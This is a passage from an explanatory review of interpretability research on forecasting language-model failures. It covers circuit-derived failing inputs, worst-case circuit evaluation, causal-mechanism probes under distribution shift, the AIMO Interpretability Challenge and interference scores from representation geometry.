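Gurnee and colleagues then examined these heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead of the previous line break. This is reasonable because "@@" marks a place in a diff where a new count might start. The researchers reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose would also draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupt the count. They inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted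 the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Inserting "@@" also led the model to wrong answers about which of two pieces of text was shorter.

To see whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they tried 180 pairs in the same place. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely output. A few were much more disruptive, and most of these looked like code or punctuation that separates items. The more a pair diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

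This result meets more of the requirements for a prediction than the addition study does. The failure was of a new kind, and the 180 pairs provide a baseline. However, the researchers did not use the circuit to rank the pairs before testing them, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the disruptive pairs they could have named in advance. They also don't say whether they predicted any illusions that they could not produce, so it is unclear how often this kind of reasoning works.

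### Pasted patches and inserted words

An analyst can sometimes deduce a failure from a single neuron, without a full circuit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier by combining labelled concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One neuron fits the description "water or river, and not blue". The method finds the parts of images where a neuron is most active, then searches for the description that best matches those parts. These neurons are in the last layer before the output, so a single weight shows how strongly each neuron supports each class. To cause an error, an analyst can therefore paste in a patch that activates a neuron supporting the wrong class.

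The same method works on text. Mu and Andreas studied a network that reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron is active when the first sentence contains "man" but not "woman" and the second does not contain "man". This neuron pushes the answer towards contradiction, so the network may wrongly answer "contradiction" for the pair "A man is asleep" and "A person is asleep", even though the first sentence implies the second. Whether it does so also depends on hundreds of other neurons that affect the answer.

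This approach can produce real forecasts because the description comes before the failing input. Mu and Andreas report that such edits change the networks' answers in predictable ways, but they call the resulting examples crude. The descriptions also fit the neurons loosely. For the image classifier, the overlap between a neuron's active regions and its description (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) averaged only 0.099, even with descriptions combining up to ten concepts. They also inspected 128 neurons and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A patch chosen from one part of such a description may work for reasons that the rest of the description doesn't suggest.

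### Searching for inputs where the circuit is wrong

Researchers usually check a circuit by its average agreement with the full network, but an average can hide the rare inputs that a failure forecast needs to get right. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases instead. They tested three published circuits: the one for names in GPT-2 small, one that completes a year with a later year, and one that fills in the next parameter in a program's documentation. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 normal inputs with every one of 1,000 altered ones, making a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on the normal input and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered input.

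They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Program documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs for the names circuit look harmless. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full network's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Several of the other worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The network is right in these cases, so an analyst who used the circuit as a stand-in would have predicted failures that don't happen.

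How severe this test is depends partly on the altered inputs. The altered input paired with the Tiffany sentence mentions Samuel and Adam, and then Daniel gives someone a drink, so "them" would be a sensible answer for that input. When the researchers allowed only altered inputs with the same place and object, average disagreement fell, but the worst cases for the names circuit were still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

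The circuit for predicting years did better, giving the same top answer as the network even in its ten worst cases. Those cases were also predictable. Most paired a year such as 1694, which leaves few later years in the same century, with an altered input such as 1601, which leaves almost the whole century.

Random tests can bound how far a circuit departs from its network on most inputs. The largest divergence among 59 random pairs has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.95^{59}$) of exceeding the divergence of 95% of all pairs. This bound does not cover the remaining 5%, which could include rare failures.

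### A web agent's errors

All of these examples use short inputs and a single, easily checked answer. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the same tools on an agent that uses live websites. The agent, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it produced an action that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a car for sale, it tried to type in a search box that the page did not have.

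The researchers first looked for components responsible for these errors. They added noise to attention heads one at a time and amplified each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes every position separately. Some changes caused errors, but not like the agent's natural ones, which were sensible actions for a different page. Amplifying one layer, for example, produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000". Changing groups of components together worked little better. The best combination corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid.

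Patching had a more basic problem. It needs two inputs that differ in one known way, like the two versions of the sentence about Mary and John, but the valid and invalid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. When the researchers tried to create a matching failure by deleting the action the agent had chosen, the agent produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged. The information the agent used to choose an action also varied. Corrupting the list of actions changed some of its choices, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history.

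A probe could still predict invalid actions at the input level, before the agent wrote them, with an AUROC of 0.80. To derive new failing pages, an analyst would need a rule for which page properties cause the error, and the study did not find one.

### Why the successes are narrow

Circuit methods suit tasks with a fixed template, because researchers can change one word at a time and compare the results. It also helps to know a correct algorithm for the task, as people do for addition but not for using a website, because researchers can then recognize parts of it in the network and think of cases that would break it.

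Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these tend to have clearer mechanisms. This is a problem for predicting failures, since the mechanisms researchers understand best may belong to tasks on which the model rarely fails. Working out a mechanism is also slow. Even after Gurnee and colleagues found relevant features, they had to test many of them on specially constructed text to learn what those features did.

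Results from a small network may not carry over to a large one. Quirke and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining lookup tables with rough estimates of size, so the column-by-column rule would predict its errors poorly. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to catch the important failures that ordinary testing misses.

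Aghzal and colleagues say agents would require benchmarks in which researchers know what triggers each failure, methods for tracing decisions spread over many components and steps, and ways to build fair comparisons when every action changes the environment. For simpler tasks, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose including worst cases when searching for circuits, which might produce circuits that stay accurate on unusual inputs.

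Better circuits would still need a stricter test of their predictions. One group of analysts could receive a circuit, while another received only the model's answers to ordinary questions. Both groups would submit the same number of inputs on which they expected the model to fail, and the organizers would run them all and publish every incorrect prediction. If both groups found the same number of failures, the circuit would not have helped predict them, however well it explained the model's successes.

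## Whether a predictive internal feature must also be a cause

Deriving failing inputs from a circuit requires knowing which components produce the answer, whereas a probe can predict errors from any activations that accompany them. Two studies reach different conclusions about whether knowing the causal components matters once the data change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, conclude that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues, who trained the 270 parenthesis classifiers, found patterns inside networks that predicted the networks' behaviour on new data, although removing the patterns sometimes made that behaviour stronger.

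### Matching a network to a simple causal model

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct procedure has two checks, one against the lower bound l and one against the upper bound u, and answers yes only if the price q passes both:

$$\text{answer} = [\,l < q\,] \wedge [\,q < u\,]$$

This procedure is a small causal model, because changing the result of a check can change the answer. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a complicated causal system, such as a network with billions of weights, behaves like a simpler one on a given task. They look for where the network stores the result of each check, then change that result and see whether the answer changes as it would in the simple model.

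This change is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the network is first asked whether a $9 item costs between $2 and $6. The price passes the lower check but fails the upper one, so the answer is no. In a second run, the item costs $7.50 and the bounds are $5 and $10, so it passes both checks. The researchers copy the part of the activations that they expect to hold the result of the upper check from the second run (the source) into the first (the base). If they have found the right part, the network should now answer yes in the base run, even though $9 is more than $6.

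The patching experiments on GPT-2 small replaced the whole output of an attention head. Here the result of a check may be spread thinly over many activations, so an algorithm called distributed alignment search learns which directions to copy:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of R are the learned directions, and $RR^\top$ picks out the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts R so that the edited runs give the answers the simple model implies. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of edited runs that give those answers.

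Huang and colleagues applied this to the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only questions it had answered correctly. They found the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. If the price failed the lower check, the model seemed to answer no without making the upper check.

### Two predictors built on the mechanism

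Suppose the model gets the same kind of question with a £ sign instead of a dollar sign. Counterfactual simulation, the first of Huang and colleagues' two predictors, tests whether the model still makes the usual checks. The researchers copy the activations for one check from the new question into several earlier runs that the model answered correctly. The score is the share of these edited runs that give the answer the simple model implies. If the model made the check as usual, all of them should. If only half do, the model has probably stopped using the mechanism, and its answer to the new question is suspect.

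Value probing, the second predictor, avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on the same learned directions to tell whether a check passed or failed. On a new question, they use the classifier's confidence as the score. Activations that clearly indicate a pass or a fail suggest the mechanism is working, while activations between the two suggest it isn't.

Both methods can miss a check that the model consistently gets wrong. Unless the researchers already know the right answer, they have to infer the expected result from the model's own output, so a model that consistently treats £9.50 as less than £9.25 could get a high score.

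Both methods make only input-level predictions. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer as well as the question, and it takes more compute as the number of edited runs grows. Someone must also have worked out at least part of the mechanism beforehand. However, neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which helps when errors are rare.

### Results on shifted data

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks: answering the price question, completing sentences with two names, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction to reveal no knowledge of Harry Potter. They changed each task in two ways that kept the correct procedure the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Half of the test inputs in each setting were ones the model got wrong.

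The table gives AUROC for seven of the ten shifted settings. The first column of results shows the best of four scores based on output probabilities, chosen separately for each row, which favors that baseline.

| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe on the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with £ for $ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
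| Two names, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | >0.99 |
| City's country, template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| City's country, unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with a misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

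Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain over earlier methods of 13.84%. The best earlier method averages 0.72 over the ten settings, so if the gain is in percentage points, counterfactual simulation averages about 0.86.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage tended to be larger when the shift lowered accuracy more. In the city task, the prompt includes two example cities from one country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and output probabilities and counterfactual simulation both predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best AUROC from output probabilities fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

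On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did no better than output probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.81. Huang and colleagues point out that these questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their multiple-choice format. The known mechanism explains how the model selects an option, but not how it works out which one is right.

Open-ended answers caused a different problem in the price task, where the model writes freely before it answers yes or no. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 on the £ questions when the researchers extracted the final yes or no, but only 0.62, no better than the baseline, when they compared the first tokens of the answers. On the Harry Potter task with longer passages, the probability of the answer tokens did better than either causal method.

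### Testing whether causality makes the difference

Counterfactual simulation differs from the other methods both in which activations it uses and in how it uses them, so its success doesn't show whether causal features are better. A fairer comparison is to train the same kind of probe on features inside the known mechanism and on features outside it. Huang and colleagues report both results, and across the ten shifted settings the causal features averaged 0.78 and the others 0.68. The causal features did better in seven settings and nearly tied in two. In the remaining setting, reworded questions about two names, the features outside the mechanism scored 0.75 and the causal ones 0.67.

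These figures favor causal features, but other features may still be useful, since guessing would score 0.50. Some features outside the identified mechanism may also affect the answer, because researchers only partly understand three of the five tasks.

Some features in early layers strongly controlled the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. For example, a model might read every price correctly and still compare some of them wrongly.

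Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on newer models. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs were correct, then predicted which verdicts were right. In one test, they built the predictors on programs in one language and applied them to programs in another, using Python, C++ and Java. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the learned causal directions had an AUROC 0.09 higher than the model's own confidence and 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss or for a different set of programming problems.

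Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from the learned directions and not from intervening on the model, which took 16 extra runs per program. Finding where a model stores its judgement may therefore help even when intervening there does not. In Huang and colleagues' study, however, counterfactual simulation usually beat value probing.

### Predicting which rule a network learned

Li and colleagues wanted to predict how a whole network would treat a new kind of input. Their training strings did not distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule, but the new strings satisfied only the counting rule. For example, "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses, but its third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. A network that counts will accept every new string, and one that checks nesting will reject them all.

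To tell the two kinds of network apart in advance, Li and colleagues looked at attention on ordinary strings. They called a position a violation if the closing marks up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third mark of "())(". Ordinary strings can contain violations because half of them break both rules. At the end of the string, where the network classifies it, some attention heads either gave every violation more attention than any other position or gave every violation less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both violations and other positions.

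Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards nesting, meaning that they rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the networks in this group that leaned towards nesting, 68% had such a head. Networks with one layer had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

The second group consisted of 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, instead of the main one, produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The main auxiliary always came first in the training sentences, so both rules gave the right question and every model reached perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences. The predictive pattern was a head in the first three layers that gave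 the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of ordinary sentences.

This head had a precision of 76% and a recall of 85% as a sign that the network would use the main auxiliary. Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks used it. Predicting the main auxiliary for all 79 would have given a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and the same F1 of 0.80. The head was still somewhat predictive, with an AUROC of 0.76 in a cross-validated test.

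For the parenthesis networks, Li and colleagues compared the heads with a baseline that uses only each network's depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small). They also tried a random forest on general attention statistics unrelated to nesting. The table shows AUROC for predicting which held-out networks followed the nesting rule.

| Evidence about the network | Held-out networks with familiar training settings | Held-out networks with unfamiliar training settings |
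|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew the training settings and how similar networks had turned out could make better predictions from that knowledge than from a network's internals. Internal evidence was more useful only when the combination of depth and weight decay was new.

### When removing a pattern strengthens the rule

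When Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns of all heads at once, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, the effect depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads attend mainly to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise to the other positions. Every new string ends with equal counts, which is not a violation, so there the sign-matching heads attend to the other positions.

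Both types of head were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Yet ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less closely and networks with sign-matching heads follow it more closely. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on the new strings. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed the average result on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

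The effects of ablation on ordinary and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24, so a causal test on familiar data can be a poor guide to a component's role on other data. A possible explanation comes from another group of eighteen one-layer networks, which classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, although that rule would have misclassified half of the negative examples among ordinary strings. Li and colleagues think these networks retained a mechanism from early in training and learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on new ones.

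The evidence that predictive heads can oppose the rule is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as a forecast requires, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The heads that supplied the forecast were therefore mostly in networks where attention supported the rule.

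A head that suppresses a rule is still a cause of the output, though not in the expected direction. The lack of any effect in the question-forming networks also doesn't prove that their heads do nothing, since other components may take over, as they did when researchers ablated the copying heads in GPT-2 small.

### Realist and instrumentalist readings

This dispute reflects an old disagreement in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict observations, whether or not its concepts refer to anything. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. For them, hierarchical structure belongs to the researcher's model of the network, and it succeeds if it predicts what the network will do. Huang and colleagues don't use these terms, but their reasoning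 fits a realist view. They expect a prediction to hold because the network really computes the variable in question.

The main argument for the realist view is that a mere correlation between a feature and right answers has no obvious reason to survive a change in the data. If the answer depends on the feature, a disturbance to the feature is more likely to affect the answer too.

Instrumentalists can reply that causal findings don't always transfer either, as the correlation of 0.24 suggests. An intervention can also mislead on the data where it succeeds. Campos and colleagues note that the copied activations may change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

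Two things can also stay correlated because they share a cause. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use hair colour to predict how a patient will respond to painkillers, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. Similarly, the training that leads a network to check nesting may also produce sign-matching heads. A prediction that relies on a shared cause should become less reliable when that cause works differently, and the AUROC of the hierarchical heads did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under unfamiliar training settings.

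### Ranking inputs and comparing networks

Both results can hold because they concern different questions. Huang and colleagues rank one network's inputs by risk, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many networks will follow. Whether a network has a hierarchical head on ordinary data is the same for every string it receives, so using that feature to rank one network's inputs would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Counterfactual simulation can rank those inputs, but it can't predict how a network will treat a kind of string until someone supplies examples of that kind.

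Li and colleagues' method therefore comes closer to a location forecast. An analyst could predict that a particular network will accept improperly nested strings with equal counts before running any of them. But the analyst would need to have thought of both rules and to know how a population of similar networks had behaved. Nobody trains 270 versions of a leading language model with different settings. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that single attention heads probably matter less in large models.

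In comparisons between networks, a feature can therefore predict failure without causing it, since even training settings predicted well. For ranking inputs, causal features have a better record than other features, but their results vary with the model, the task and the type of shift.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A competition now under way, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, could test causal and correlational methods on the same cases. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, accepted the challenge for its 2026 meeting. It is separate from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems. According to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renaming the variables, adding irrelevant facts or introducing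 typos. They have to predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

Such failures occur in strong models. In examples the organizers selected, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organizers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases with at least eight models. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website describes a simpler version, in which entrants see either a model that passed every robustness check on a problem or one that relied on a spurious pattern.

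Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on a sample of cases from one model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the last input token was right up to 58% of the time, with a reported uncertainty of 7.5 points. A classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning was right up to 69% of the time, with a reported uncertainty of 10 points. The organizers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December, but no results appear to have been published by 5 December.

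Entrants may use weights, activations, output probabilities and any other statistics of the model's behaviour. The published rules don't seem to stop them from rewording a problem themselves and running the model on the result, which would be testing the model rather than predicting its failures from internal evidence. An entry could also score well by learning which models are fragile in general, since the public data cover every type of model in the test. The organizers' baselines don't include a predictor that uses only the model's identity and the type of change, so they don't show how well this strategy works.

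Campos and colleagues found a similar problem when they predicted whether programs were correct. Their predictors transferred to new benchmarks largely by detecting problems the model tended to fail on, and were much worse at ranking different programs written for the same problem. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change, which should help to distinguish these abilities. Small differences between entries will still mean little, because at 69% accuracy even 240 independent cases would give a margin of error of about six points. The real margin will probably be wider, since the cases come from only 30 problems.

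## Predicting failing combinations from the geometry of representations

Another approach is to examine the directions that represent concepts in a model's activation space. If two concepts have similar directions, the model may confuse them when a question needs both. An analyst could therefore list risky combinations before anyone writes a question that contains them. Probes and counterfactual simulation can judge an input only after someone has written it, and deriving failures from a circuit requires working out the circuit first.

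### How overlapping features interfere

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Many researchers think networks represent features as directions, so that the activations h are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition.

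The simplest way to read feature i is to measure how far the activations extend along its direction $w_i$. If all directions have length 1, the reading is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(w_i, w_j)\, f_j$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's true value and the sum is interference from the other features. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

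*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features share a plane at angles of 120°, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the right values. If the first two features are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish this case from all three being absent.

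Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Questions that combine concepts are harder to handle with this arrangement because they need several features at once.

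### From compressed sensing to an interference score

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to look for combinations of concepts that a model will handle badly, without running the model on them. Their argument starts from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements. Exact recovery is possible under mild conditions if only a few of the numbers are nonzero. Here the numbers are feature values and the measurements are activations, so the activations can preserve all the information even when feature directions overlap.

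However, that guarantee assumes there is no noise. When there is noise, recovery becomes less reliable as the directions become more similar. Lu and colleagues assume that real models read their features imperfectly, and that the overlap that matters is among the features relevant to the question. They measure it with a score called compositional interference:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

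S is the set of relevant features, |S| is their number, and $a_i$ is the estimated direction of feature i. The formula adds up each direction's overlaps with the others, takes the largest total and divides it by the number of features.

Suppose a command combines "jump", "left" and "twice". The cosine is 0.6 between the directions for "jump" and "left", 0.1 between "jump" and "twice", and −0.2 between "left" and "twice". Adding the absolute values of each word's cosines gives totals of 0.7 for "jump", 0.8 for "left" and 0.3 for "twice". The score is the largest total divided by the number of directions, which is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. If "jump" and "left" were at right angles, the largest total would be 0.3 and the score would be 0.10. With only two directions, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine.

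The theory supports this score only loosely, so the case for it depends on experiments. The theory gives a number of dimensions that is enough for reliable recovery, and that number grows with the overlap. A model with fewer dimensions loses the guarantee but may still recover the features. A language model's true features are also unknown, so Lu and colleagues estimate the directions from activations on example texts.

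### Synthetic commands

The first experiments used SCAN, a benchmark in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands. They estimated each word's direction by averaging its activations over training commands, then ranked the test commands by interference.

The paper's conclusions come from networks with accuracy between 20% and 99%. Thirteen networks fall in this range, and the paper gives precision-recall areas for 11 of them. All 11 areas are above the failure rate, which is what a random ranking would score, but the margin varies. A network with 12 dimensions, trained on 4% of commands, scored 0.459 against a failure rate of 0.297. One with 8 dimensions, trained on 16%, scored 0.257 against 0.234.

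In 11 of the 13 networks, errors were also more strongly correlated with interference than with how often the words in a command appeared in the training data or how often they appeared together.

The researchers then trained networks from different random starting weights on identical data, and kept 75 of them. If the geometry contains information specific to each network, a network's own ranking should predict its failures better than another network's ranking does. Judging by the reported average rank, it did so only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the predictive information seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

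### Two-step questions

The next experiments used language models and questions such as "the birth year of the author of *1984*". Lu and colleagues ran each model on the two parts, "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and compared the activations at the last token of each. They kept only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly, so errors on the full question came from combining them.

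| Model | Failure rate | Precision-recall area | Correlation between interference and correctness, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The areas under the precision-recall curves are high mainly because the models failed on most of these questions. They exceed the area for a random ranking by 0.05 to 0.10. This gain is 41% of the distance between a random ranking and a perfect one for Llama-3.2-3B, and about 24% for the other two models.

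The paper's main text reports a much stronger correlation of −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B (the appendix gives a magnitude of 0.885). The researchers sorted the questions into bins by interference and compared the bins' average accuracies, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. For single questions, the correlation is −0.210, so interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right. The score could help a developer assemble a harder test set, but it is a weak predictor of whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

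The result also depends on correcting the activations, which cluster by type of prompt. Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B became positive, at 0.178, and the precision-recall area fell to 0.778, slightly below the failure rate. They identified the clusters for this model by looking at plots of its activations and used an automatic method for the other two models.

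### Facts in other languages

A model may correctly name the capital of Spain when asked in English but not when asked in Dutch. Lu and colleagues treated a question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's direction from the English question. For each of ten languages, they collected activations on ordinary text and found a set of directions that captured most of their variation. The score measures how much the fact's direction overlaps with the language's directions, so computing it doesn't require translating the question.

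For Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking's precision-recall area exceeded the failure rate in all ten languages. The gain was largest for Dutch (0.419 against 0.219) and smallest for Korean (0.769 against 0.710). Across Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the area exceeded the failure rate in 19 of 20 cases, 18 of them by a statistically significant margin.

The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, where the ranking scored 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-based fact with a language. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the method should be less effective for any language a model handles very well.

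### What the forecaster must already have

Computing the score for a particular combination doesn't require running the model on it, but choosing how to compute the score does require running the model on some combined questions. Lu and colleagues picked the layer that supplied the activations by testing the layers on 10% of the combined questions. A developer following this procedure would have to write or translate a sample of combined questions, run the model on them and mark the answers. The test questions came from the same collections as this 10% sample, so the experiments don't show whether a layer chosen for one kind of combination suits another.

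The forecaster also has to test the model on each part separately and grade its answers. For two-step questions, the forecaster must already know the answer to the first step, because the second part includes it (George Orwell, in the example). The method also leaves out questions where the model gets one of the parts wrong, so its results don't measure how often the model would fail across all questions.

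A forecaster with a marked sample could also use a simpler method. The two-step questions came from 26 datasets, so the forecaster could predict each question's risk from its dataset's failure rate in the sample. For the language models, Lu and colleagues compare their ranking only with the overall failure rate, so it is unclear whether geometry would predict failures better than this method.

A developer deciding what data to collect would want forecasts for whole categories, such as questions about national capitals in Japanese. Demand scales can provide these from a model's past results. Lu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts from the geometry of a model's representations by measuring, for each category, the overlap between sets of directions. For two-step questions, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.61 on Llama-3.2-3B, but weaker and not statistically significant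 on OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For multilingual facts that were not used to choose the layer, the correlation was significant in five of the ten languages and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

### When overlap helps

Overlap can also be useful when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. Related words ended up with similar directions, especially when the networks had few dimensions. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so interference from "December" added to the correct signal for "Christmas" and helped the network reconstruct it.

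Compositional interference doesn't account for the sign of the cosine or how often concepts occur together, so it can't distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap. This may explain why, in the two-step results for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within the tenth of questions with the highest interference. Lu and colleagues suggest that the most similar concepts may help each other. A developer who can test only a few combinations would choose them from this part of the ranking.

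### Measuring how a model combines words

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) measures how regularly a model combines words. If the model treats "twice" consistently, one rule should convert the activations for "jump" into those for "jump twice" and the activations for "walk" into those for "walk twice". An and Du fit such a rule and call its average error the homomorphism error.

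An and Du trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, with up to 15 meaningless words inserted in the training commands. As they added more, average accuracy on new, longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error rose. A curve relating this error to accuracy explained 73% of the variation in average accuracy across noise levels. But they fitted the curve to those same averages, so the 73% doesn't measure how well it predicts held-out failures.

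It is also unclear what the error measures. An and Du define the activations for "jump twice" as the average of the activations for its two words. A rule that receives both words' activations, as the one in their training method does, could reproduce that average exactly.

Their method gives one number for the whole model, so it doesn't indicate which new commands will fail. It also needs activations from phrases the model has already combined, whereas Lu and colleagues can score a new combination from its parts alone.

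### Predicting trouble with new kinds of image

Geometry may also help predict how well an image network will cope with categories it has never seen. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) looks for warning signs in how a network represents familiar images, much as doctors use blood pressure to assess the risk of future illness.

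The activations for all images of one category form a cloud of points. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud spreads in is the participation ratio,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

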